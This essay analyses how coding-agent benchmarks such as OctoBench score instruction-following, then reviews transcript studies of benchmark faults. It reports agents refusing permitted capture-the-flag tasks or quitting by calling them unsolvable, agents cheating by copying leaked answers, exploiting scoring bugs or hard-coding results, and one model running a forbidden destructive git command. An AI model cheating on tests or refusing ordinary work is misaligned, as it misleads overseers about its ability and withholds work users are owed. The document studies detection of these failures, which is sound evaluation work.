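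The models differ by only 6 points in the share of checks passed, but by 18 points in the share of tasks passed. They differ most clearly on skills. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all the skill checks in 58% of the tasks that had them, and MiniMax-M2.1 did so in 12%.

The scaffold columns appear to contain different tasks. In the public part of the dataset, described in *OctoCodingBench*, each task is assigned to only one scaffold, with 54 in Claude Code, 11 in Kilo and 7 in Droid. Results for skills also exist only for Claude Code. A model's lower score in Kilo may therefore come from harder tasks, although Ding and colleagues conclude from the columns that some models perform poorly when the scaffold changes.

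*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it reports results for the same tasks in two scaffolds. The benchmark has 100 coding projects in which a user adds and changes requirements over about seven turns. GLM-5.2 satisfied every constraint in 12.7% of turns with Claude Code and in 6.7% with OpenCode.

The published scores for OctoBench also vary. When MiniMax (2026) announced the public version, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect scores on 36.2% of tasks, compared with 28.1% in the paper. The public version has only 72 of the tasks, which may explain the difference. Its documentation defines the check score as "Passed checks / Total checks" and does not mention leaving out untriggered checks. MiniMax had not yet released the scoring code when it published that documentation, so outsiders could not tell which denominator it had used. MiniMax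 also makes the second-place model in both rankings.

### Why so many runs are perfect

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of checks but only 28.1% of tasks. Ding and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that agents are fragile over long tasks. However, any all-or-nothing score falls as the number of checks grows. If each check had an 85.6% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of passing all 32.7 would be

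0.856^32.7 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. The observed share is some 45 times higher. The low task score is therefore no evidence of an extra difficulty in following many rules at once. The surprising part is how many runs are perfect.

The failures must be concentrated in some runs. An agent that fails 14.4% of checks makes 4.7 mistakes per task on average. If 28.1% of runs have no mistakes and all checklists are equally long, the other runs average about 6.5 mistakes each.

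Several things could produce this pattern:

- One mistake can fail several checks. An agent that never invokes the expected skill also fails the checks on choosing the right skill and following its workflow.
- Some tasks may be much harder than others, so that models nearly always break a rule in one task and nearly never in another.
- The number of checks that applied may be smaller than 32.7. Eight independent checks would give about the observed share of perfect tasks, but it seems unlikely that three quarters of the checks dropped out.

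Differences in difficulty between a task's checks can't explain it. For a given average chance of success per check, passing every check is less likely when the chances are unequal, because the product of several probabilities is largest when they are equal.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of real projects, supports the explanation that tasks differ. It compares instructions in project files with 6,541 commits that coding agents made in 268 repositories. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never. A task that contains a rule that agents never follow will fail in every run, no matter how many other rules the agent follows.

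Because of this clustering, the benchmark's 7,098 checks provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, so margins of error should treat all the checks of a task as one group. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 coding tasks, removes some of this dependence during scoring. If a missing file makes several dependent checks fail, it keeps the most serious failure and treats the others as having had no opportunity. Wen and colleagues' results show weaker clustering. GLM-5.2 met 80.4% of constraints, with about 13 constraints per turn. If failures were independent, it would have met every constraint in 5.9% of turns, and the observed share was 12.7%.

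### When instructions conflict

The instructions in OctoBench's main tasks do not contradict one another. To find out which source a model follows when two conflict, Ding and colleagues made a separate set of 32 tasks, each with exactly one such conflict. A judge model decided which instruction the agent had followed.

| Conflict | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|
| System prompt against user | Followed the user in 40% to 64% of cases |
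| System prompt against project file | Followed the system prompt in 61% to 94% |
| User against project file | Followed the user in 67% to 96% |

Models thus disagreed about whether the system prompt or the user comes first, but all put both ahead of the project file. Their choice also depended on the subject of the instruction. When the system prompt forbade emoji and the user asked for them, three models always obeyed the system prompt and two never did. When it forbade `git reset --hard`, a command that discards work, and the user asked the model to run it, six models always refused and GLM-4.6 never did. In one run, GLM-4.6 checked the state of the repository and suggested a backup before running the command.

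These percentages come from few runs. The percentages for the system prompt against the project file are consistent with 17 or 18 runs per model, so one run shifts the result by about 6 points. In the conflicts Ding and colleagues describe between the system prompt and the user, the system prompt always contains the restriction and the user always makes the request, so a model that prefers caution would appear to prefer the system prompt.

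Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the two rules between sources, so that each rule appeared equally often in each place. They tested nine models on four pairs of conflicting rules in 916 runs. On average, models followed rules in project files as often as those in system prompts and user messages, and favored all three sources over tool descriptions and skill descriptions. This order did not hold for every model. Project files may therefore have ranked low in OctoBench because of the content of the rules that Ding and colleagues put in them.

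Both experiments also depend on a record of the model's context. If the scaffold shortened the project file and cut the conflicting line, a model that followed the user had no conflict to resolve.

### Which rules should count

Suppose a task has 30 rules that always apply and four that apply only once the agent opens a skill. Agents A and B both follow all 30 rules that always apply. Agent A also opens the skill and breaks two of its four rules, while Agent B never opens it.

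| Denominator | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Only checks that applied | 32/34 = 94.1%, fails the task | 30/30 = 100%, passes the task |
| All 34 checks in the files | 32/34 = 94.1%, fails the task | 30/34 = 88.2%, fails the task |

B ranks first with OctoBench's denominator, although A followed every rule that B followed and two more. Counting all 34 rules puts A first, but it treats B as having broken four rules it never saw. That would be unfair if the scaffold had failed to list the skill, or if the task did not require it. But if a competent agent would have opened the skill, leaving out the four rules rewards B for not opening it.

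If the task were about that skill, OctoBench would detect that B didn't invoke it, because the checklist would include that check. With the check added, A scores 33/35 (94.3%) and B scores 30/31 (96.8%), so B now fails the task too but still passes a higher share of its checks. The safeguard covers only the skill that the task is about. It would not help with, for example, a rule that the scaffold loads when the agent first works in a directory.

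Opening the skill adds checks and removes none. Under all-or-nothing scoring, this can only lower the chance of a perfect run, unless the skill's text helps the agent pass other checks. Ding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for protection against agents that strategically avoid triggering rules, but an agent can also benefit by simply overlooking the skill.

The wide differences in how often models read skills make this a practical problem. In OpenHands, Li and colleagues measured reading rates of 92% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for Kimi K2.6. Suppose two models with these rates are equally obedient. Each follows all the permanent rules in half of its runs and, if it opens the skill, independently follows all of the skill's rules half the time. If r is the reading rate, the share of perfect tasks is

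0.5 × (1 − r + 0.5r) with untriggered checks left out

0.5 × 0.5r with unread rules counted as broken

The first formula gives 27.0% for the model that reads more and 35.5% for the one that reads less. The second gives 23.0% and 14.5%. Which model ranks higher depends on the denominator, even though neither is better at following the rules it has read.

The same problem complicates Ding and colleagues' finding that the share of perfect tasks falls as runs get longer for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. They attribute the decline to the growing history, but a longer run also gives more rules a chance to apply, and hard tasks tend to take longer. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that part of the decline is real. Their checklists follow from the user's instructions regardless of what the agent triggers, yet the share of individual constraints that Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied fell from 82%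 in the first two turns to 58% in the ninth and tenth.

### A rule the model read and a rule that applied

OctoBench excludes a check if it did not apply in the run. There are two different reasons why a rule might not apply. The model may never have received it, or it may have received the rule but never met the situation that the rule is about. The invented rule against editing the vendor folder shows the difference:

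| Was the rule in the context? | Did the agent need to change something in the folder? | What the run can show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Whether the agent follows the rule |
| Yes | No | Little, because the agent had no reason to break it |
| No | Yes | Whether the agent looks for rules before it acts, or whether the scaffold failed to supply them |
| No | No | Nothing about this rule |

The results should include the third row because the user still has an unwanted edit. But it would be wrong to call the edit disobedience when the agent hadn't read the rule about the folder. Evaluators need the record of each request to place a run in the right row.

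*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) provides a real example of the third row. It tests four agents on open-source projects with policies on contributions made with AI. Some policies require the agent to disclose that it used AI, and others require it to refuse the work or leave a step to a human. Without a hint, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs. Scoring the agents only on rules they had read would therefore discard over 96% of these runs.

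When the researchers quoted the policy in the prompt, disclosure of AI use rose to 77% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. But three of the four agents still never refused a prohibited task, and the fourth, GPT-5.5, refused in only 10% of runs. The researchers needed both denominators to find that failing to read the policy explains much of the missing disclosure but hardly any of the missing refusals.

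### What to report alongside the score

A single score can't distinguish an agent that ignores rules from one that never finds them. For each conditional rule, an evaluator could report:

- the share of runs in which the rule entered the context before the agent had to apply it, and why it did not in the others;
- the share of those runs in which the agent followed it, with the number of runs;
- the share of all runs in which the agent both received and followed it.

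If every run offers an occasion to apply the rule, the third figure is the product of the first two. For the two models in the earlier example, the figures for the skill's rules would be 92%, 50% and 46% for one and 58%, 50% and 29% for the other. The models have the same second figure because they are equally obedient, so the difference in their results comes from the first. The second figure can still mislead if a model opens a skill only on easy tasks, but forced loading removes that bias.

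Researchers in other fields already report both kinds of rate. *EndoGov* (2026) describes a system for assessing the risk of endometrial cancer. It reports one rate of rule violations for cases where the system correctly recognized the trigger, and another for the whole system. The first rate was 0.0%, partly because it was calculated from 212 cases that excluded 12 with a borderline trigger. A rate that depends on a trigger should therefore be reported with the number of cases excluded.

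The reading rate also needs a separate check, because an agent may skip a skill whose description is poor. *Skill Roulette* (2026) measures how often coding agents invoke skills, and first tests each skill on a task where it is clearly relevant. The researchers use a skill only if the agent invokes it in every one of at least 59 runs, which is enough to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%. If the agent later skips the skill under other conditions, a poor description is unlikely to be the only reason.

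When comparing models, an evaluator can also limit the score to checks that applied to all of them. Like OctoBench, Huang and colleagues leave out cases where a rule had no opportunity to apply, but they then repeat the analysis on the 2,430 of 3,342 rule instances for which all 12 models had a clear pass or fail, so that every model has the same denominator. On these instances, they could not distinguish any model from the next one in the ranking. However, this method removes rules that only some models triggered, which are often the conditional rules the evaluator wanted to study.

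An evaluation needs a stated convention for scoring runs that end early. An agent that crashes after three steps triggers few rules, so it could pass a high share of its checks under OctoBench's method. *SIGIL* (2026), a system that turns skills into programs, is stricter and counts an applicable requirement as failed if the run stops before the agent has met it.

### Obedience or habit

An action that matches a rule in the context does not prove that the model followed the rule, because the model might have acted that way without being told. Huang and colleagues tested this by running tasks with a rule withheld, to see what models do by default. They then labeled the rules that go against these defaults, using their own judgment where the test was inconclusive. All 12 models did worse on the labeled rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, followed 85.9% of all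 rules but 78.6% of those that went against its defaults.

*Skill-Use* (2026) applies this idea when selecting checks. Reviewers remove a check if a strong model would probably pass it without the skill. OctoBench has no such filter, so some of the 80% to 86% of checks that models passed may reflect habit. Agent B might also comply with some of the skill's four rules by chance, so counting all four as broken would misstate even its behavior.

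### Rules the reference agent never triggered

OctoBench's checklists can include a scaffold's hidden rules only if they appeared in the reference agent's 16 runs. If a trigger has probability q in each run, the chance that at least one run contains it is

1 − (1 − q)^16

A trigger that occurs in 10% of runs has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 16 runs. For a trigger that occurs in 5% of runs, the chance is 56%. If GPT-5.1 never makes a certain formatting mistake, its runs will never reveal the correction that the scaffold sends after that mistake. Another model may make the mistake often and then ignore the correction, but the checklist won't check for this. The method therefore covers the rules that matter to agents resembling GPT-5.1 better than it covers other rules.

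Running several different reference agents would reduce this problem. So would adding checks whenever a new model triggers an unknown rule, although the evaluator would then have to rescore the earlier models.

Later benchmarks start from the rules instead. Huang and colleagues collected 642 rules, based partly on instruction files in public projects, and placed some of them in the system prompt, tool descriptions, skills, project files and user messages. Wen and colleagues had a model write constraints into project files and user messages, and then derived a checklist for each turn. Neither set of rules depends on what a reference agent did. But these benchmarks mainly test rules that their designers wrote, so they mostly miss the reminders that a scaffold adds on its own, which OctoBench can find.

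### Shortened records and fallible judges

OctoBench's judges read the merged and shortened transcripts, so they may count a rule as received even if compaction had removed it before the model needed to apply it. Without the full traces, outsiders can't recompute which checks applied.

Wen and colleagues rely less on the written record. They use scripts to check objective constraints, such as a required word or an exact number of lines. For other constraints, a judge agent inspects the project and can run commands in it. On 400 constraints, both methods agreed with people about 92% of the time. The final files do not show which instructions were in the model's context, so inspecting the project can complement a record of model calls but cannot replace it.

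In the published version of OctoBench (July 2026), Ding and colleagues had two experts score about 200 checks to compare their verdicts with the judge's. The experts agreed with each other on 91.0% of the checks and with the judge on 81.5% on average. About half of the judge's verdicts in this sample were passes, compared with over 80% of the judges' verdicts in the whole benchmark, so the error rate in the benchmark may be different.

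Even rare errors matter for the all-or-nothing score. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the checks an agent passed, and these errors are independent, a perfect run with the average 32.7 checks has only a 72% chance of a perfect score. At 2%, the chance is 52%. Faulty checks have the same effect. Human auditors found that over 95% of OctoBench's checks were clear and based on evidence. If close to 5% are faulty, an average task has about 1.6 faulty checks.

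The three judges ranked the eight models similarly. No model moved by more than one place between judges, and no judge ranked its own model unusually high. However, all three read the same shortened records and used the same checklists, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors in either. The scores varied more than the ranks. GLM-4.6 passed 15.1% of tasks with GPT-5.1 as judge and 10.7% with Gemini 3 Pro.

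Huang and colleagues found much less agreement when they replaced their GPT-5.2 judge with Claude Opus 4.7 on 200 verdicts. Both judges gave a clear result in only 116 cases, and they agreed on 62.1% of those. The kappa was 0.163, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In the other 84 cases, at least one judge found that the rule had no opportunity to apply, did not have enough evidence, or produced an error. The choice of judge can therefore change how many cases are scored as well as how many pass.

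Some newer benchmarks avoid judge models where they can. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gives agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and uses 824 programmed criteria to check the files and services after each of 65 tasks. This catches agents that falsely report compliance, but it can miss a forbidden step that left no trace in the final state. *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, uses code to check the order of events and tool use as well. Its grader has 53 strict rules, and an agent must pass all those that apply. If a task refers to a rule that the grader does not support, the grader reports a benchmark error instead of a violation by the agent.

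Code could also solve part of the denominator problem. A program can search the stored requests to check whether a rule's text was in a given request. A judge model would only have to decide whether the situation called for the rule and whether the agent followed it.

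## What reading the transcripts has shown about benchmark scores

Recorded runs can also show whether a benchmark score reflects an agent's ability. An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses to try or because the task is broken, and the score is the same in each case. It may also pass by finding the answer online. Several groups have read transcripts, the readable versions of recorded runs, to find out how often agents pass or fail for reasons other than ability and how much this changes the scores.

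### The method, with refusals as the example

Dubois and colleagues explain the method using their own tests of models on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent solves a security puzzle to obtain a hidden string, the flag. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read the transcripts to look for the reason.

1. They chose a question: did the evaluation work as intended? To interpret the runs, they also noted the token limit, the tools and what the prompts told the agents.
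2. They read a sample of low-scoring runs. Some agents had declined key steps, often calling them too dangerous, and others had stopped halfway.
3. They wrote a search rule that looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in the models' messages. It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words.
4. They wrote a prompt for a judge model, which read each run from start to finish and chose one of four labels: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoided the task without saying so, or a persistent refusal with no attempt.
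5. They compared the judge's labels with a researcher's on 400 runs. The labels matched in 99.0% of cases.
6. They counted the refusals of each model. To relate these counts to the scores, an evaluator could rerun the tasks that a model refused.

The judge had to read whole runs because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials on 10 and then 20 runs, a problem with the prompt sometimes led the judge to carry on with the security task instead of grading the run.

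The 99% agreement comes from an easy kind of label and a single human labeler. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the new prompt on the same labeled runs. The revised prompt may fit those runs better than new ones, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on labeled runs that weren't used to write it. The new definition is also harder to apply, because an agent that works for 200 steps and wrongly concludes that a task is impossible may have reached the limit of its ability rather than refused.

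### How far to trust a judge's flags

Judge models do worse on faults that are harder to define than a refusal. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had two models look for four kinds of fault and compared the results with human grades. The table gives recall (R), the share of real faults that the judge flagged, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flags that were correct.

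| Fault | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had access to the answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The task left the answer format unclear | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| An agent could pass by guessing | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| A tool failed | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4 found 74% of the tool failures, but its F1 for them was only 0.27 because real tool failures were rare and the judge also flagged 11% of the runs that had none. If 30 of 1,000 runs had a real tool failure, the judge would flag 22 of those and 107 of the other 970, so about five of every six flags would be false alarms.

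An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If s is the judge's recall, c the share of faultless runs that it leaves unflagged and f the share of all runs that it flags, the true share of faulty runs is

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, f is 0.129, and the formula gives back 3%. If c were 0.88 instead of 0.89, the same flags would imply only about 1.5%. When a fault is rare, a small error in c greatly changes the estimate, so it is safer for people to check the flagged runs themselves.

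Many of the judges' false alarms came from missing background knowledge. CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce published research, leaves Python packages uninstalled on purpose because setting up the software is part of the task. A judge that read only the transcript mistook the missing packages for a defect. The human grades also have a weakness, because the graders could see the judges' output while grading the test runs, which may have increased agreement between the two.

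Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many runs someone has to read before concluding that a fault is rare. If a share p of runs has the fault and a reader notices it with probability s, the chance of noticing nothing in n runs is

(1 − p·s)^n

If 5% of runs contain a fault, a person who notices 80% of faults has to read about 75 runs to have less than a 5% chance of finding none. A judge that notices half of them has to read about 120. These figures assume the runs are independent. Ten attempts at one broken task all contain the same fault, so 75 runs of different tasks are much better evidence than 75 runs of only eight tasks.

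### Refusals that counted as failures

The largest published study of refusals in agent transcripts comes from UK AISI, which ran nine unnamed models ten times on each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, for the total of 6,390 runs mentioned earlier. The institute first read a sample of failed runs by hand, then used message counts, keyword searches and a judge model to see how common the problems were.

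One model, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. These runs were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages were apologies for being unable to comply. B4 typically entered the apology into the tool for submitting flags. The scaffold treated each one as a wrong flag and prompted the model to continue, with no limit on submissions. B4 called this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In the results, these runs looked like long, unsuccessful efforts.

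UK AISI reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Refusals lower this figure more when they are concentrated on certain tasks than when they are spread randomly across attempts. Suppose a model would solve each task in 20% of serious attempts. Without refusals, it has an 89% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, the chance falls to 78%. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks and none at the others, it solves 62% of tasks on average. B4's refusals seem to have clustered by task. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it ran hardly any commands or Python code. UK AISI does not know how many more tasks B4 would have solved without refusing.

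Other models stopped trying without refusing outright. In failed runs, B1, B2 and B3 used 20% to 60% of their messages to say that the task was unsolvable, ask for more information or give the user instructions. The newest model from each developer almost never did this. Part of the improvement in scores from older to newer models may therefore come from greater persistence rather than greater skill.

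Two other details affect what these scores measure. The scaffold did not send the models' earlier reasoning back to them, which can lower the scores of some reasoning models considerably. The two reasoning models from one developer also produced very little reasoning, which a reader could not have guessed from the configuration because UK AISI had set reasoning effort to high.

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the published summary of this study, understates refusals by leaving out B4's 30% refusal rate. It reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered the provider's policy detector in 30%, but in the full study both figures match the same model, B5. The judge model found almost no refusals by B5 on the ten unsolved tasks it checked, while a keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of B5's transcripts. Checking a few tasks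 can easily miss a problem that occurs mainly in others.

### Conflicting instructions and leaked examples

Besides refusals by the model, transcripts have exposed faults in the text that scaffolds and benchmarks give it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe the 21,730 runs behind HAL. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The team used Docent, Transluce's transcript search software, to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks in detail.

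One of these was AssistantBench, which tests web research. The benchmark tells the agent to return an empty answer if it can't find the information, but the scaffold tells it to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models responded to the conflicting instructions by submitting an explanation of why they were not answering. The grader treated the explanation as an answer, which lowered accuracy and precision (the share of submitted answers that are correct).

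Each instruction makes sense by itself, so a reviewer who looked only at the benchmark's repository or only at the scaffold's would find nothing wrong. The instructions conflict when the scaffold puts both into one request. The score then partly measures how a model resolves the contradiction, and a model that happens to follow the benchmark's version gains an advantage unrelated to web research.

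AssistantBench's instruction not to guess sometimes led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold an answer when it had found the right information but was not sure the information was sufficient. Other agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns without doing the required search.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined transcripts from TAU-bench Airline (also written τ-Bench), the customer service benchmark. Its official repository included a scaffold that shows the model a few worked examples before the task, and some of these examples were tasks from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they removed the scaffold from their results. In this case the fault was in the prompt files, so anyone who had compared the examples with the tasks could have found it before the first run.

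Some of HAL's other figures are harder to interpret. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. This does not mean that the obstacles caused 40% of the failures, because agents that succeed may meet them almost as often. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to compare how common a problem is in passed and failed runs, and then to calculate a risk ratio:

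risk ratio = success rate of runs with the problem / success rate of runs without it

If agents succeed in 30% of runs with an obstacle and 33% of runs without one, the ratio of the two rates is 0.91, and removing the obstacles would probably change little. Even a low ratio may reflect task difficulty, since hard tasks take longer and give an agent more chances to meet an obstacle. HAL's finding that agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed has the same problem, because agents may check more often when they already have a plausible answer.

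### Answers that agents looked up

Refusals and broken instructions mostly lower scores, while cheating raises them. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using judge models to help look for cheating. Three judges receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each identifies the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reports a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

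The judges can also mark cases in which cheating led directly to a successful solution. An agent that tries to cheat and still fails the task does not inflate the score, although the attempt may matter for a safety assessment.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, CAISI found that agents on Cybench came across published solutions online and took the flags from them. It also found agents in other tests that exploited bugs in the scoring code or returned hard-coded answers. The HAL transcripts include eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the correct answer in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Mohl and colleagues found agents on SWE-bench Verified that read later versions of the project's code, including the human fix for the bug they were supposed to repair.

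Whether an agent cheated often depends on its instructions. In one CORE-Bench run, the task told GPT-5.4 to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The model opened the plotting script and copied the labels from there. If the task had asked only for the labels, this would have been a sensible way to find them. The judges and the human grader counted this shortcut as a serious fault in the benchmark, because the agent could pass without reproducing any research.

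Even a full transcript doesn't always show whether a model cheated. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key that was not in the prompt or any tool result, so the model had probably learned it in training. Neither the human grader nor the judges were sure whether this was cheating or ordinary use of background knowledge.

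The instructions can also be wrong about the agent's surroundings. Suppose the prompts in a security test describe a simulation, but a configuration mistake gives the agent internet access, and it breaks into a real system. Someone who read only the prompts would think the agent had attacked a practice target as instructed, while someone who had only the network records might think it had knowingly attacked a real organization. An evaluator would need both to judge the agent's behavior, as well as the tool results that could have revealed the mistake to the model.

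### The faulty half of TAU-bench Airline

The most detailed attempt to calculate how far faulty tasks distort a score is Kirgis and colleagues' study of TAU-bench Airline. They examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty:

- In nine tasks, the expected solution broke the airline's policy, for example by canceling a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel.
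- In eight, the instructions for the simulated customer were ambiguous. In one of these, the model playing the customer confused the direction of a flight.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading was wrong. One tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

The study measures reliability with pass^5, the probability that an agent solves a task in five out of five independent runs, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solved task i in c_i of n_i runs, the estimate is

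pass^5 = (1/T) Σ_i [ C(c_i, 5) / C(n_i, 5) ]

where T is the number of tasks and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all such groups of five in which every run succeeded. An agent that solves a task in 8 of 10 runs gets 56/252, or 22%, for that task.

Pass^5 requires all five runs of a task to succeed, so occasional faults lower it sharply. If a third of runs fail because ambiguous instructions mislead the simulated customer, an otherwise perfect agent has a pass^5 of (2/3)^5, or about 13%.

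With the 25 faulty tasks excluded, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Each half of the benchmark contributes equally to the original average, so if x is the average on the excluded half, then

(40.0% + x) / 2 = 20.8%

and x = 1.6%. Agents almost never solved the excluded tasks five times in a row.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had underestimated the agents' capability by nearly 50%. This assumes that, once repaired, the 25 tasks would be about as easy as the other 25. The new average describes only the tasks that were sound to begin with, and nobody ran the agents on repaired versions of the rest. The result for the whole benchmark could be quite different:

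| Average pass^5 on the 25 tasks after repair | Average on all 50 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1.6%, as before | 20.8% |
| 20% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 40.0% |

The way the researchers found the faults also made a large increase in scores more likely. They began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, and used these to develop the judge's instructions. Those instructions told the judge to flag a task only if the run had failed. The judge would therefore miss faults that let agents pass when they should fail, and correcting those faults would lower the scores. Removing tasks that agents rarely solve also raises the average score, even if the tasks are sound. On a benchmark with 25 easy tasks and 25 very hard ones, leaving out the hard ones could also double the score.

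There is good evidence, however, that most of the faults are real. People checked the tasks by hand and recorded a specific reason for each of the 25. Many of the reasons don't depend on how often agents failed, such as an expected solution that violates the written policy. Kirgis and colleagues also finished their analysis before learning that a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same benchmark. That team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. If both teams had picked tasks at random, they would have had about 12 in common.

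The judge models were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. They found 92% and 96%, respectively, of the tasks people considered faulty, but a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks people considered sound. Removing every task GPT-5 flagged would have left only 15 of the 50.

The transcripts also showed a difference between agents that the scores did not capture. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline would care about this difference because real customers may push harder and more often than those in the benchmark.

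### Whether transcripts help automated audits

Reading transcripts takes time and money, and an auditor can find some faults by reading only the task files. Two studies compare automated benchmark audits with and without material from agents' runs.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Given only the task files, the model reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. They repeated the audit on eight benchmarks with the agents' transcripts and test results added. On average, the share of tasks with a reported major fault rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with only minor faults fell by 2.4 points.

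The two kinds of audit overlapped less than these totals suggest. On average, the audit without transcripts flagged only 53% of the problems that the audit with transcripts reported as major. The transcripts exposed problems that appear only when the task runs, such as changes in the environment, while the task files were better for finding ambiguous descriptions and leaked tests. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since a model can reach different conclusions when it audits the same files twice.

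An auditor that sees an agent fail may also tend to blame the task. Excluding the tasks it flags would then raise the scores whether or not the tasks were faulty. Wang and colleagues tested for this and report that agents' failures do not explain the additional findings. A manual check confirmed 92% of 25 major faults from the audit of SWE-bench Verified with transcripts. For audits without transcripts, it confirmed 73% of 56, but those faults came from 12 benchmarks, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

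*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing program named BenchGuard and reports a rise in recall from 83.3% to 91.7%, a figure others have since cited. The figure is for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks. The set has 12 confirmed defects, and the number found rose from 10 to 11. Mohl and colleagues attribute the rise to "full agent transcripts", but BenchGuard added only the program the agent wrote, its evaluation result and the evaluation log to the judge's input. The judge did not see the agent's messages, its tool calls or the requests its model received.

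| Auditing model | Defects found from the task files, out of 12 | With the agent's program and results added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| At least one of the five | 11 | 12 |

The additional material helped four of the five models, and two of them gained more than Opus. But Tu and colleagues found the 12 defects in their own audits before the benchmark's creators confirmed them, so the list may leave out defects that BenchGuard tends to miss. On a second benchmark, BIXBench, the additional material had mixed effects.

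The same two percentages appear elsewhere with a different meaning. With only the task files, Opus found 83.3% of the defects counting exact matches and 91.7% counting partial matches as well. Wang and colleagues' auditor got the same two results on that benchmark. A reader who sees the two numbers together has to check whether the difference comes from added evidence or from a looser definition of a match.

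Evidence from runs seems to help automated audits find more faults, though how many more is uncertain. Neither study tested whether a complete record of every request is better than an ordinary transcript. To find a fault like the conflict in AssistantBench, an auditor would need at least the system prompt and the task as the model received them.

### Objections and replies

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis. One is that evaluators should instead build better benchmarks, with tasks, tools and graders that work properly, so that nobody needs to read transcripts to find faults. Kirgis and colleagues reply that evaluators can't foresee everything an agent will do, especially in long tasks. ScienceAgentBench supports this reply, since several rounds of review by its creators and nine subject experts had missed its 12 defects.

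However, BenchGuard found 11 of those 12 without any material from agents' runs, so better review before release would have caught most of them. But review can't replace transcripts for problems that depend on the model or the scaffold, such as B4's refusals. A benchmark's creators also can't check its instructions against those of a scaffold that someone writes a year later.

Others argue that only outcomes matter, because an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded, and separate tests can cover safety. Kirgis and colleagues respond that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success may depend on something specific to the test. Their response is convincing for an agent that copies an answer from the published dataset, because a real customer's problem has no such dataset. It is less convincing when the shortcut would also exist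 in ordinary work. For example, a scientist might well look in the plotting script to find out what a line in a plot represents.

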